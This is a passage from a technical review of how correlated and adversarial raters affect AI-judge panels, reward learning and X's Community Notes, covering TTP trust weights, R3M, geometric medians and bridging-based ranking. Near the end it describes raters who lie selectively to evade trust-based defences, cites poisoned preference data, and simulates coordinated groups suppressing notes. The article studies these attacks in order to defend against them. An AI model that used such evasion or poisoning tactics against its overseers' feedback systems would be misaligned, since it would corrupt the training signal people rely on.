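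On MNLI, the main dataset, the panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been. It was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge, which was right 67.5% of the time, but barely more accurate than the best judge. On the other datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel. Kohli points out that earlier work in favour of panels had compared them with the average judge.

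The pattern of errors on MNLI also provides a test of the beta-binomial model, which the second section assumed without testing. The table compares the observed results with the model's predictions for nine judges with the same mean accuracy and correlation.

| | Observed | Beta-binomial | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges right | 29.0% | 28.8% | 2.9% |
| All nine judges wrong | 5.1% | 4.7% | 0.004% |

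The beta-binomial fits these frequencies well, although it has only two parameters and neither was chosen to match them. This is only one panel on one dataset, so the beta-binomial may not fit elsewhere, but it is a better default than assuming independence.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli calculates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges' votes had been independent.

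The effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or added some randomness to the models' answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### How much shared difficulty explains

Judges may err together simply because some items are hard. Kohli allowed for this when simulating independent votes:

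1. Divide the items into three equal groups according to how much the 100 people disagreed about them.
2. For each judge and each group, estimate how often the judge gives each possible label when a particular label is correct.
3. Draw every judge's vote independently at those rates and take the majority. Repeat this 10,000 times for each item.

The simulated judges therefore do worse on items that divide people, as the real judges do, but their errors are otherwise unrelated. This simulation produces the 94% prediction for MNLI. Shared difficulty, measured this way, accounts for only 6.8% of the shortfall. With ten groups instead of three, it accounts for 13.5%, and 66% to 87% of the shortfall remains unexplained across the datasets.

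A second test shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This kept the judges' error rates and the effect of item difficulty but removed any other connection between their errors. The mean correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

Both tests define an item as difficult when people disagree about it, but an item that people find easy may still mislead models. On the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, about half of the errors were seeing a contradiction where there was none. In the beta-binomial, a shared tendency like this would count as item difficulty, which includes anything that misleads all the judges. The tests therefore rule out human disagreement as the main cause of the correlation, but they don't show whether the models share training data, learned similar habits from one another's output or misread the same sentences for unrelated reasons.

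### The human majority as the truth

Some of the judges' errors on MNLI are debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had given the same answer as the judges. Such items may have no single right answer, in which case the judges share an interpretation with a minority of people.

However, disputed labels don't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still supplied only 2.67 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.30.

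The choice of gold label matters more for the comparison with human labellers. Kohli estimates that ten people supply 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The estimate uses ten labels drawn at random from the 100 that people gave each item. The most common of those 100 labels counts as correct, so on a two-way choice the method can never count a majority of people as wrong. If 70 of 100 people fall for a trick question, the trick answer is recorded as correct and the other 30 people as mistaken. The method therefore hides errors that people share but counts errors that models share. Drawing labels at random also removes any lasting similarity between particular people. Human labellers may well be less correlated than AI judges, but a fair comparison would need gold labels that don't come from the same people.

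Correlation between errors is only defined if some answers are wrong, so for questions of taste, these experiments can't measure how far AI judges share preferences that a population of users is divided over.

### A panel that beat its best member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a larger panel to check product data at Amazon. Each item pairs a product description with a claim about the product, such as that its colour is silver. The judge decides whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Seven models from different developers each judged 12,726 items with three prompts, making 21 judges.

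The 21 judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so the panel had about 2.6 effective votes. It was still right on 95.2% of items, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. A panel with few effective votes can therefore be more accurate than its best member. Whether it is also depends on how much more accurate the best judge is than the others.

The size of the lead is uncertain because of how Scarinci and colleagues obtained the gold labels. The program that generated the items gave each one a provisional label. If the panel's majority agreed with that label, the team accepted it without further review, which happened for 88.9% of items. An expert decided the rest. On the accepted items, the panel's majority is automatically scored as right, and any judge that disagreed with it is scored as wrong.

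Scarinci and colleagues had an expert review 400 of the accepted labels, and the expert rejected 12. From this, they estimate that 2.1% of all the final labels are wrong. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. If the best judge had answered half of the mislabeled items correctly, its accuracy would stay at 92.1% and the panel's lead would shrink from three points to one. If the judge had answered all of them correctly, it would overtake the panel. A second expert, who didn't see the first one's answers, rejected 5 of the 400 labels, which would leave the panel a larger lead.

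Unanimous verdicts were much more reliable here than in Kohli's study. The experts reviewed 100 of them and rejected none, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The correlation is similar in both studies, but these judges are more accurate, averaging 88%. For 21 judges with that accuracy and a correlation of 0.36, the odds that a unanimous verdict is correct are about 300 to 1 under the beta-binomial model. An organisation therefore needs to know both the correlation and the accuracy of its judges before it accepts unanimous verdicts without review.

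In the two studies, using models from different developers worked better than giving one model different prompts. In Scarinci and colleagues' panel, one model's errors under two different prompts had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for models from different developers. Three judges from different developers with the same prompt were right 91.8% of the time on average, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time.

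Choosing models from different developers lowers the correlation only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60 despite coming from different developers. A panel of the best model from each of the seven developers had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

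### Whether better aggregation helps

Kohli also tested whether other ways of combining the votes could make up for the correlation, and concluded that they couldn't. The best of the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes.

| | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Weights equal to accuracy | Weights based on correlations |
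|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gold labels | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 94.1% |

The first two alternatives to a majority vote don't account for dependence between the judges. Weighting by accuracy could hardly have changed the results on MNLI, where the judges' accuracies range from 64% to 72%. The five weakest judges have a combined weight of 3.30 and the four strongest have 2.78, so the weights can't overturn even a five-to-four majority. They can only break ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items.

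The last rule does use dependence, by giving less weight to judges whose errors resemble those of other judges. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli considers it unstable and leaves it out of the 11% figure.

That figure applies to the rules tested, not to aggregation in general. On SNLI, a weighted vote that put all its weight on the best of the nine judges would have closed 46% of the gap, although identifying that judge requires gold labels. Kohli argues that no weighting can extract a third independent perspective from about 2.2 effective votes. But the effective number of votes only describes the precision of a plain average. In the separation theorems described earlier, a rule that uses the pattern of agreement can be nearly perfect when the average vote is misleading.

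Balasubramanian and colleagues tested such rules on real data with six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. Three of the six were also in Kohli's panel. All three tasks required yes/no answers:

- **Relevance:** does a passage from Wikipedia answer a question? There were about 3,000 items.
- **Toxicity:** is an online comment toxic? The 4,000 comments came in equal numbers from four levels of toxicity, and the gold label was yes if at least half of the human annotators had called the comment toxic.
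- **Summaries:** is a summary of a news article accurate? About half of the 1,100 summaries contained errors that the makers of the dataset had added while keeping the text plausible.

The team used expectation-maximisation, without gold labels, to fit every model except the plain majority vote, and averaged the accuracy over 20 random splits of the data.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
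|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising model, shared couplings | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, separate couplings | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The Ising model with separate couplings, which lets judges' dependence differ between yes items and no items, beat the weighted vote by 7 or 8 points on every task. This improvement is much larger than any in Kohli's table, even when both are measured as the share of the gap to independent voting that they close. A majority vote was wrong on 20% of the relevance items, so the gap there can't be more than 20 points. The Ising model gained 10 points over the majority vote, so it closed at least half of the gap. By the same reasoning, it closed at least 32% of the gap on toxicity and at least 20% on summaries.

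The most obvious explanation is that the two studies tested different rules. Kohli didn't fit an Ising model, and the one rule that used correlations was a weighted vote, which gives each judge's vote the same weight no matter which other judges agree. The tasks may also have suited the Ising model. If most judges miss the same subtle errors in summaries, they will agree more or less closely on bad summaries than on good ones, and separate couplings for the two can use that difference. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't test whether this explains the improvement.

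Tuning could also explain their result. They adjusted the methods' settings by hand "for best performance". If they measured performance against the gold labels, the Ising model may have benefited more because it has more settings to adjust, and a user without gold labels couldn't tune it the same way. The main comparison also leaves out the best single judge, which beat the panel on three of Kohli's four datasets. The accuracy of 0.68 on summaries, where guessing would score about 0.50, could still be lower than that of one good judge.

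In both studies, giving judges different weights while treating their errors as independent improved little on a majority vote, by at most 0.8 points in Kohli's study and 1 to 3 points in the other. Modelling the dependence between errors can gain more on some yes/no tasks, but it may not do so on a new one. A direct test would be to fit an Ising model, with settings fixed in advance, to Kohli's AlphaNLI and RewardBench votes, since both tasks have two possible answers.

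A developer can run a similar comparison on a small trusted sample. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items, and a sample of that size would usually also reveal a lead as large as the best judge's 6.5 points on SNLI. The developer would have to test their own judges, because every model in these three panels dates from 2025 or earlier and newer models may share different mistakes.

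## Experiments with deliberately bad raters

In these experiments, researchers choose the raters' errors instead of studying the errors of existing AI judges, as in the previous section. They take a task whose right answers they know and simulate raters who mostly get it right, then add raters who answer at random, always answer wrongly or copy one another. They train a reward model or classifier on the combined ratings and measure how much worse it performs than one trained on the right answers. Because they know which raters are bad, they can also check whether a method identified them.

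### Trust weights that can turn negative

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don’t Trust, or Flip*, use this design to test TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), a method for learning a reward from several raters' comparisons. It adds one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = σ(αⱼ · (r_A − r_B)).

The number αⱼ is the rater's *trust weight*. If it is positive, the rater's labels count as given; if it is near zero, they hardly count; and if it is negative, the model reverses them. Training fits the rewards and the trust weights together. The developer needs to know which labels came from the same rater, but not which raters are reliable.

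The gradient of the loss shows how the weights separate. Write Δ for r_A − r_B, and let y be 1 if the rater prefers A and 0 otherwise. The derivative with respect to αⱼ is the sum, over that rater's comparisons, of

(σ(αⱼΔ) − y) · Δ,

and each training step moves αⱼ in the opposite direction. When αⱼ is near zero, σ(αⱼΔ) is about ½. A label that agrees with the current rewards then pushes the weight up by about |Δ|/2, and a label that disagrees pushes it down by the same amount. An honest rater's weight therefore rises and a consistent liar's falls below zero, while a random rater's pushes cancel out.

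Agreeing and disagreeing labels push a rater's weight by unequal amounts once it moves away from zero. Suppose every comparison has a reward difference of 2 and a rater's weight has reached 0.5. The model's predicted probability that the rater agrees with it is then σ(1) = 73%. An agreeing label pushes the weight up by 0.54 and a disagreeing one pushes it down by 1.46, so the weight stays the same on average if the rater agrees 73% of the time. A rater who agrees 5% of the time ends up with a weight of −1.47. In this simple case, 2αⱼ equals log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the rate of agreement. The best weighted vote gives the same weight to a source of known accuracy q, but TTP has to measure q against rewards that it is learning from the same labels.

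When a rater always agrees, a higher weight always fits better, so αⱼ grows without limit and learning stalls. Hosseini and colleagues therefore squeeze the weights into the range from −1 to 1 and divide them all by the largest. They also multiply each rater's loss by that rater's share of the total trust, which stops the model from fitting random labels.

All the trust weights start equal and positive, so the model initially treats every rater as equally reliable, and the majority sets the direction of the rewards. This initial direction matters because, as described earlier, reversing the signs of all the rewards and trust weights leaves every probability unchanged. The paper proves that this sign and an added constant are the only ambiguities if shared comparisons link the raters. The theorem doesn't apply to the experiments, where no two raters label the same pair and only the common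 reward model connects them. The paper claims robustness only when reliable raters are in the majority.

### Robot tasks with one bad rater in four

In the main experiments, three simulated raters judge clips of a robot's behaviour by the true reward. A fourth either reverses every preference or chooses at random. The baselines are PEBBLE, which treats all labels as equally reliable; RIME, which filters out labels that contradict the model's current predictions and reverses some of the most suspicious; and MCP, which blends comparisons to dilute false labels. A robot trained directly on the true reward indicates the best result to expect. Each result is an average over ten runs.

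| Task | Fourth rater always wrong | Fourth rater random |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping an object into a target | TTP comes close to training on the true reward; RIME and MCP do worse; PEBBLE fails | TTP and RIME clearly beat the other two; TTP is ahead of RIME late in training |
| Opening a door | TTP keeps a high success rate, with a larger lead than in sweeping; PEBBLE drops sharply | TTP does well |
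| Making a simulated cheetah run | TTP does best of the four but falls short of training on the true reward | TTP does about as well as the others |

The trust weights had the expected signs in every task, although on the cheetah task they were still changing when training ended. TTP's advantage is clearest with the rater who is always wrong, because reversing that rater's labels recovers a quarter of the data, while a random rater's labels contain no information to recover. The paper presents these comparisons as learning curves without a table of final scores, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

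### How many reliable raters are enough

In a fourth task, a simulated figure learns to walk using labels from five raters. Hosseini and colleagues tested only TTP on this task, varying the mix of raters and the number of labels. The highest possible score is 1,000.

| Reliable | Random | Always wrong | 500 labels | 5,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 891 | 938 | 943 |
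| 4 | 0 | 1 | 660 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 454 | 872 | 949 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 65 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 381 | 314 | 942 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 74 | 188 | 24 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 36 | 17 | 14 |

Every mix with a reliable majority scored above 940 with 10,000 labels. This is much better than what has been proved for the worst case. With five sources, Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee would require all five to be honest. With 500 labels, two liars among five raters ruined learning, but with 5,000 the figure walked better than it did when those two raters answered at random. A rater who is always wrong is as informative as an honest one once the model has identified them.

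The results were erratic without a reliable majority. Two reliable raters and three random ones were eventually enough. But when a liar replaced one of the random raters, the score reached 829 and then fell to 66 with more labels, even though reliable raters outnumbered liars two to one. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward led the robot to produce less useful clips for later comparisons. With three liars out of five raters, more labels only made the results worse, as one would expect if the model had learned the reward with its sign reversed.

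### Bad labels as rare outliers

Trust weights are no use if the developer doesn't know who gave each label, or if generally reliable raters make occasional bad mistakes. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, attach the correction to the label instead. Their method, R3M, gives comparison i its own adjustment δᵢ:

P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) = σ(r_w − r_l + δᵢ).

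A large δᵢ lets the model account for a strange label without changing the rewards. Training adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ|, which keeps most of the adjustments at zero, in line with the assumption that bad labels are sparse outliers. The best adjustment for given rewards is

δᵢ = max( log(1/λ − 1) − (r_w − r_l), 0 ).

Substituting this into the loss shows that the gradient from any one label, taken with respect to the reward difference, has a magnitude of at most λ. Normally, a label that contradicts the current rewards by a margin of 3 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.95, about 20 times that of a label that agrees by the same margin. Under R3M with λ = 0.1, the contradicting label's gradient has magnitude 0.1, only about twice that of the agreeing label.

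The accompanying theorem bounds the squared error of the rewards by order (s + N)/n, where s is the number of bad labels, N the number of rewards to estimate and n the number of comparisons. The error shrinks to zero if s grows more slowly than n. If one rater in four always lies, s/n stays at one quarter, so the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery in the setting TTP was built for.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, using feedback with three kinds of mistake: errors concentrated on close comparisons, judgements based mostly on the end of a clip, and reversed labels on the clearest comparisons. R3M had a higher average than ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings, though several gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The table gives the robot's performance as a share of what it achieves when trained on the true reward, at the highest rates of two of these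 kinds of mistake.

| Mistakes | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On close comparisons | Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| On close comparisons | R3M | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| On the clearest comparisons | Ordinary training | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| On the clearest comparisons | R3M | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Both methods fail on the second kind of mistake. At its highest rate, it would reverse a quarter of the labels (16 in a batch of 64), the same share as one liar among four raters. TTP worked with that share on its own tasks. It had an advantage because its data identified which labels came from the liar, but the tasks and the pattern of errors differ too much for a direct comparison. R3M may also perform worse in practice than its results suggest, because the team chose its settings using the robots' true performance, which a developer relying on human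 labels can't observe.

R3M also improved a language model, Llama-2 7B, in dialogue and summarisation, as judged by Claude 3. It helped both when the team reversed labels at random and when they left the data unchanged. Bukharin and colleagues infer from the second result that the original datasets probably contain a small share of bad labels. This evidence is indirect, because reducing the influence of surprising labels could help for other reasons, such as genuine disagreement between people.

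### Copied raters

TTP and R3M don't model copying, but older experiments on classification do. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (Herde, Huseljic and Sick, 2023) trains a classifier together with a second network that predicts when each rater will be wrong. The second network represents each rater by a list of numbers, and raters who make similar mistakes end up with similar lists. The method gives less weight to raters whose lists resemble many others. If nine of ten raters were exact copies, each copy would ideally get a weight of 5/9 and the tenth rater a weight of 5, so the nine copies together would count as much as the tenth rater.

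The first test began with ten simulated raters: six ordinary ones, three that were right only on certain classes or certain kinds of item, and one adversary that was right 5% of the time. The team then added ten copies of the adversary and ten of each of two specialists, for a total of 40 raters. Each rater labelled a random 20% of the training items. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting classifiers on new items.

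| Training labels | Printed letters | Clothing | Photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.2% | 78.7% | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| Rater model, no allowance for copying | 94.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 95.0% |
| Rater model, less weight for similar raters | 94.7% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| True labels | 96.2% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 96.6% |

Modelling each rater's errors gained 5 to 23 points over a majority vote. Also allowing for copying changed the result by at most 0.3 points, and made it worse in half the cases. One likely reason is that the copies labelled items the original rater hadn't. Each copy labelled a different fifth of the items, so eleven copies together covered 91% of them, compared with 20% for the original rater alone. The full method did 0.7 to 2.9 points better with the 40 raters than with the original ten.

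In the second test, the team added 90 identical random guessers to the original ten raters. An average item now had 20 labels, 18 of which were the same random answer. This time the full method beat the version without weights and all five rival methods, three of which did not consistently beat a majority vote by a wide margin. On the letters, the 90 guessers together received about as much weight as a single specialist. Herde and colleagues conclude that modelling correlation helps when there are many correlated spammers but brings no consistent gain when the correlated raters are useful.

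Later research on AI feedback has addressed both correlated and adversarial raters. The Ising models and CARE, described earlier, represent dependence between AI judges, and TTP applies negative weights to reward learning. The reported TTP experiments don't include raters who copy one another's random answers, the case where the 2023 weights made the most difference.

### A geometric median for AI judges

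Acharya and colleagues study panels of AI judges that score an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Panels usually average their judges' scores, but a single extreme score can move the average by any amount. Their method, RoPoLL, instead uses the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' score vectors. Each judge has the same pull on this point, however far away its scores are.

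Suppose two judges score an answer (3, 3) and (3, 2) on two attributes, and a faulty third outputs (0, 500). The average is (2, 168). The geometric median is (3, 3), and it would still be (3, 3) if the third judge had output (0, 5). A computer can find it by repeatedly averaging the judges' scores, weighting each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, until the estimate settles.

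The trimmed mean and the median of each attribute are simpler robust statistics than the geometric median. With a trimmed mean, as with Guo and Kong's truncated mean, the developer must choose how many scores to drop. Taking the median of each attribute separately requires no such choice, but it misses combinations of scores that are odd only when seen together. The geometric median avoids both problems and tolerates any minority of bad judges, such as one in a panel of three.

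The team collected scores from 13 open-weight models on three datasets of rated answers and formed panels of three. It then replaced individual scores at random, at rates of up to 50%, with four kinds of false score:

- **Zeros**, which a program records when it can't read a judge's output. This happened naturally to 0.6% of scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed 33% of the time.
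- **Inverted scores**, which rate good answers low and bad answers high.
- **Random extremes**, with each attribute set to the minimum or maximum by a coin flip.
- **Wild values** far outside the scale.

How much the geometric median improves on the average depends on how the raters fail. With 40% wild values on HelpSteer 2, a dataset with scores from 0 to 4, the typical error was 4,951 for the average and 9.2 for the geometric median. An error of 9.2 is still useless on a five-point scale, and a developer could reject any score above 4 anyway. Random extremes are a fairer test because each score is valid on its own. At a rate of 30%, the geometric median reduced one panel's error from about 1.45 to 1.18, or 19%. With zeros and inverted scores, the two methods stayed within 0.3 points of each other. With no false scores added, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the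 average's, and with unbiased random noise, the average did slightly better.

The paper also reports mean correlations between judges of 0.49 on two of the datasets and 0.71 on the third. These are correlations between scores, not errors, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula for the effective number of votes, although Acharya and colleagues use them that way to argue for panels of three. A second measurement, closer to ρ, is the correlation between judges in whether their scores fell within a set distance of the reference scores. It was 0.45 to 0.53, which makes three judges worth about 1.5 independent ones. With so few effective votes, the paper's guarantee for correlated judges no longer bounds the chance of a large error.

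The injected failures, by contrast, were independent across judges. At a failure rate of 30%, at least two of the three scores are false on 22% of items. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the case where all the judges fail together, which a robust statistic can't fix. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test on naturally occurring failures.

### Raters who adapt to the defence

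The bad raters in all these experiments follow a fixed rule. None of them lie selectively to keep a good reputation or change tactics when a method starts to discount their ratings. A rater who reverses every label is among the easiest liars to handle, because a single negative weight corrects for the reversal.

A rater might instead answer honestly on 90% of comparisons and lie about one topic. If the reward differences are again all 2, TTP would give this rater a positive weight of about 1.1, and each lie would multiply the odds in favour of the wrong answer by nine. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a single weight per rater is too simple when reliability varies with the situation, and propose weights that depend on context. R3M could catch the lies if honest labels on the same topic contradicted them, but if the liar had supplied most of the labels on that topic, the honest ones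 would look like the outliers.

The simulated honest raters are idealised too. In the robot experiments they all judge by the same true reward, so they have no shared blind spots that might make them look like colluders. The threat is still real. Hosseini and colleagues cite research in which deliberately poisoned preference data degraded both language models and robot controllers. But how people coordinate and respond to a defence has to be studied in deployed systems such as Community Notes, where real raters have their own reasons to influence the result.

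## Community Notes as a working treatment of correlated raters

Community Notes is a crowdsourced fact-checking program on the social network X. Contributors write short notes that add context to potentially misleading posts, and other contributors rate those notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". It began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. By late January 2025, contributors had given 127 million ratings to 1.85 million notes (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*). Only 3% of those ratings were "somewhat helpful", so nearly all the feedback is binary.

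X states on its help page that a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. X publishes the scoring program in its code repository and links to daily releases of the notes and ratings, so outside researchers can rerun the algorithm on real data. According to its *Community Notes* page, Meta uses a similar program on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead of third-party fact-checkers.

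### Why a majority of ratings isn't enough

Contributors tend to vote in political blocs. If a note corrects a politician, the politician's supporters may reject it and opponents may approve it, regardless of its quality. Ratings from one camp are therefore correlated, and a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than a few dozen. Under a majority rule, the camp with more active raters would decide which notes appear. An early version of Birdwatch used a simple majority threshold, according to Selvam and colleagues.

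Weighting raters by accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because there are no gold labels that both camps would accept, and the Dawid-Skene model treats a minority's stable views as errors.

By 2022, when Twitter made notes visible to all its US users, it was using *bridging-based ranking*, which favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Twitter presented this as a way to counter engagement-based ranking, which often helps divisive content spread.

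### The model

The algorithm codes "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It models the rating that rater i gives to note j as

rating = μ + lᵢ + hⱼ + xᵢ·zⱼ + noise.

- **μ** is a global mean, the same for all ratings.
- **lᵢ** is the rater's *leniency*, the tendency to rate notes more or less generously than others do.
- **hⱼ** is the note's *helpfulness*, which raises its ratings from everyone equally.
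- **xᵢ·zⱼ** is the rater's position on a learned axis multiplied by the note's position. It raises the rating if both are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm infers the positions from who agreed with whom on which notes, without any data on raters' politics, and the resulting axis typically corresponds to political orientation. The method is called *matrix factorisation* because it arranges the ratings in a table of raters and notes and approximates the table by products of a number for each row and a number for each column. The product plays the same role as the hidden factor in the latent-factor models described earlier. As in those models, the sign of the positions is ambiguous, but this is harmless because the algorithm works without identifying which camp is which.

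The algorithm fits the model by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large parameters. The penalty matters because a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of notes (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*). It also makes a new rater start near the centre of the axis and move away only as their ratings accumulate.

X's basic rule is to show a note only if its estimated helpfulness h exceeds 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a second condition, that the note's position z must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes with a strong slant.

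### A popular note that fails

Suppose there are two camps of raters, at positions −0.5 and +0.5, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. The global mean is 0.17, the value that Truong and colleagues report for the full dataset. A hundred people rate each of two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the camp at +0.5 | 81 of 90 | 35 of 50 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the camp at −0.5 | 1 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
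| "Helpful" ratings in total | 82 | 70 |
| Note's position z | 0.80 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness h | 0.33 | 0.53 |

With the raters' positions fixed, estimating h and z means fitting a straight line to a note's ratings, plotted against the raters' positions. For note A, the line runs from an average rating of 0.1 at −0.5 to 0.9 at +0.5. The slope is z, and h is the line's height at the centre (0.5) minus the global mean, which gives 0.33. Note A has 12 more "helpful" ratings than note B, but X would show only note B.

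These figures leave out the penalties. Truong and colleagues list a penalty weight of 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.03 for positions. If the algorithm multiplies these weights by the average number of ratings per note, about 69, h becomes 0.31 for note A and 0.48 for note B, which doesn't change the outcome.

The penalties decide the result when only one camp rates a note. The line then has no second point to pass through, and either a high h or a high z could explain the support. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times as large, the algorithm attributes much of the support to position. If 100 raters at +0.5 all rate a note helpful, h is only 0.35. But if they are at +0.4, h is 0.44, which is above the threshold. To guard against such cases, X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the axis, and sometimes more.

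### How agreement across camps counts as evidence

The effective number of votes accounts for the precision lost when raters are correlated. Community Notes also uses this correlation to infer which raters belong to the same camp. Agreement within a camp then mostly affects the estimate of a note's slant, while agreement across camps affects the estimate of its helpfulness.

In the two-camp example without penalties, h is the average of the two camps' mean ratings, minus μ. If the remaining errors are independent and equally variable, n₁ ratings from one camp and n₂ from the other estimate h as precisely as

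4·n₁·n₂/(n₁ + n₂)

evenly divided ratings. For note B this is 100, and for note A it is 36. If another 900 people from the larger camp rated note A, the figure would rise only to 39.6, and it could never pass 40, four times the size of the smaller camp. A camp can't gain much influence by recruiting more of its own members, but each extra rating from the smaller camp has a large effect.

This treatment assumes, among other things, that a single axis captures the main division between raters. Suppose 40% of each political camp owns a cryptocurrency and rates a note critical of it unhelpful, while 80% of everyone else rates the note helpful. The average rating is 0.48 in both camps, so h is 0.31 and the note fails. Because the owners are spread evenly along the political axis, the model treats the ratings driven by their shared interest as broad disapproval.

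More axes could capture such groups, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might then reward agreement across differences in taste, such as writing style or humour. X uses one axis for practical reasons. Goyal and colleagues support using one axis by citing research that found a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in US Congress roll-call votes. But politicians vote under party discipline, and contributors in other countries may be divided along different lines.

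After adjusting for leniency and position, the model also gives all raters equal influence on h, even if some of them rate at random. It assumes that the rest of each rating is independent noise. If ten people on the same side copy one another, the algorithm counts their ratings as ten independent ones, because position accounts only for their shared leaning and not for the mistakes they copy.

### Simulated notes of known quality

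Real notes have no agreed quality score, so Truong and colleagues simulated ratings for notes whose helpfulness they had set. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. They copied the number of ratings per note and per rater from the real data, along with the mix of "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings, then ran X's June 2025 code on the simulated ratings. The simulated raters followed the algorithm's model, with one axis and independent noise, so the test favoured the algorithm.

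In a preliminary test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With realistic numbers of ratings, it missed 30–40% of helpful notes even without bad raters or polarisation, according to the paper's discussion, although the results section puts the figure above 40% in every condition. The two tests also used different distributions of helpfulness, but the large gap suggests that scarce ratings cause many of the errors.

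Many of these errors were close calls. In the same baseline condition, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published. The errors became more serious when honest raters differed more:

- When raters varied widely in leniency, the algorithm missed over 80% of helpful notes.
- When the notes themselves were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those published were unhelpful.
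- When people mostly rated notes from their own side, both kinds of error increased. The model then had fewer opportunities to observe agreement between camps.

Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. X's algorithm has a filter that removes a rater if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the notes' eventual status. The filter worked while bad raters were rare, but once they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the consensus enough to pass the filter, and the algorithm published no helpful notes. Other methods that judge sources by agreement have the same weakness.

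A coordinated group that targeted only one side's notes had to be larger, about 20% of raters, to suppress all of that side's helpful notes. The share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%, while notes from the other side were almost unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes by political side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

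The real dataset had 1.15 million raters, so the 5% and 20% thresholds correspond to about 58,000 and 230,000 accounts. The simulated bad raters also knew each note's true helpfulness, which makes them more effective than real ones. But the simulation assigned raters to notes at random, whereas a real group can concentrate on a few notes and would need far fewer members to affect them.

Data from the platform are consistent with the algorithm often withholding helpful notes, but don't prove that it does. Truong and colleagues cite a count in which X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Some of the unpublished notes were presumably poor, and others may have received too few ratings. The estimate of how often the algorithm wrongly withholds notes comes from simulations.

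### Giving more weight to raters who recognise quality

Goyal and colleagues propose a change to the assumption of equal influence. Their method, Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization (QS-MF), adds one number sᵢ for each rater:

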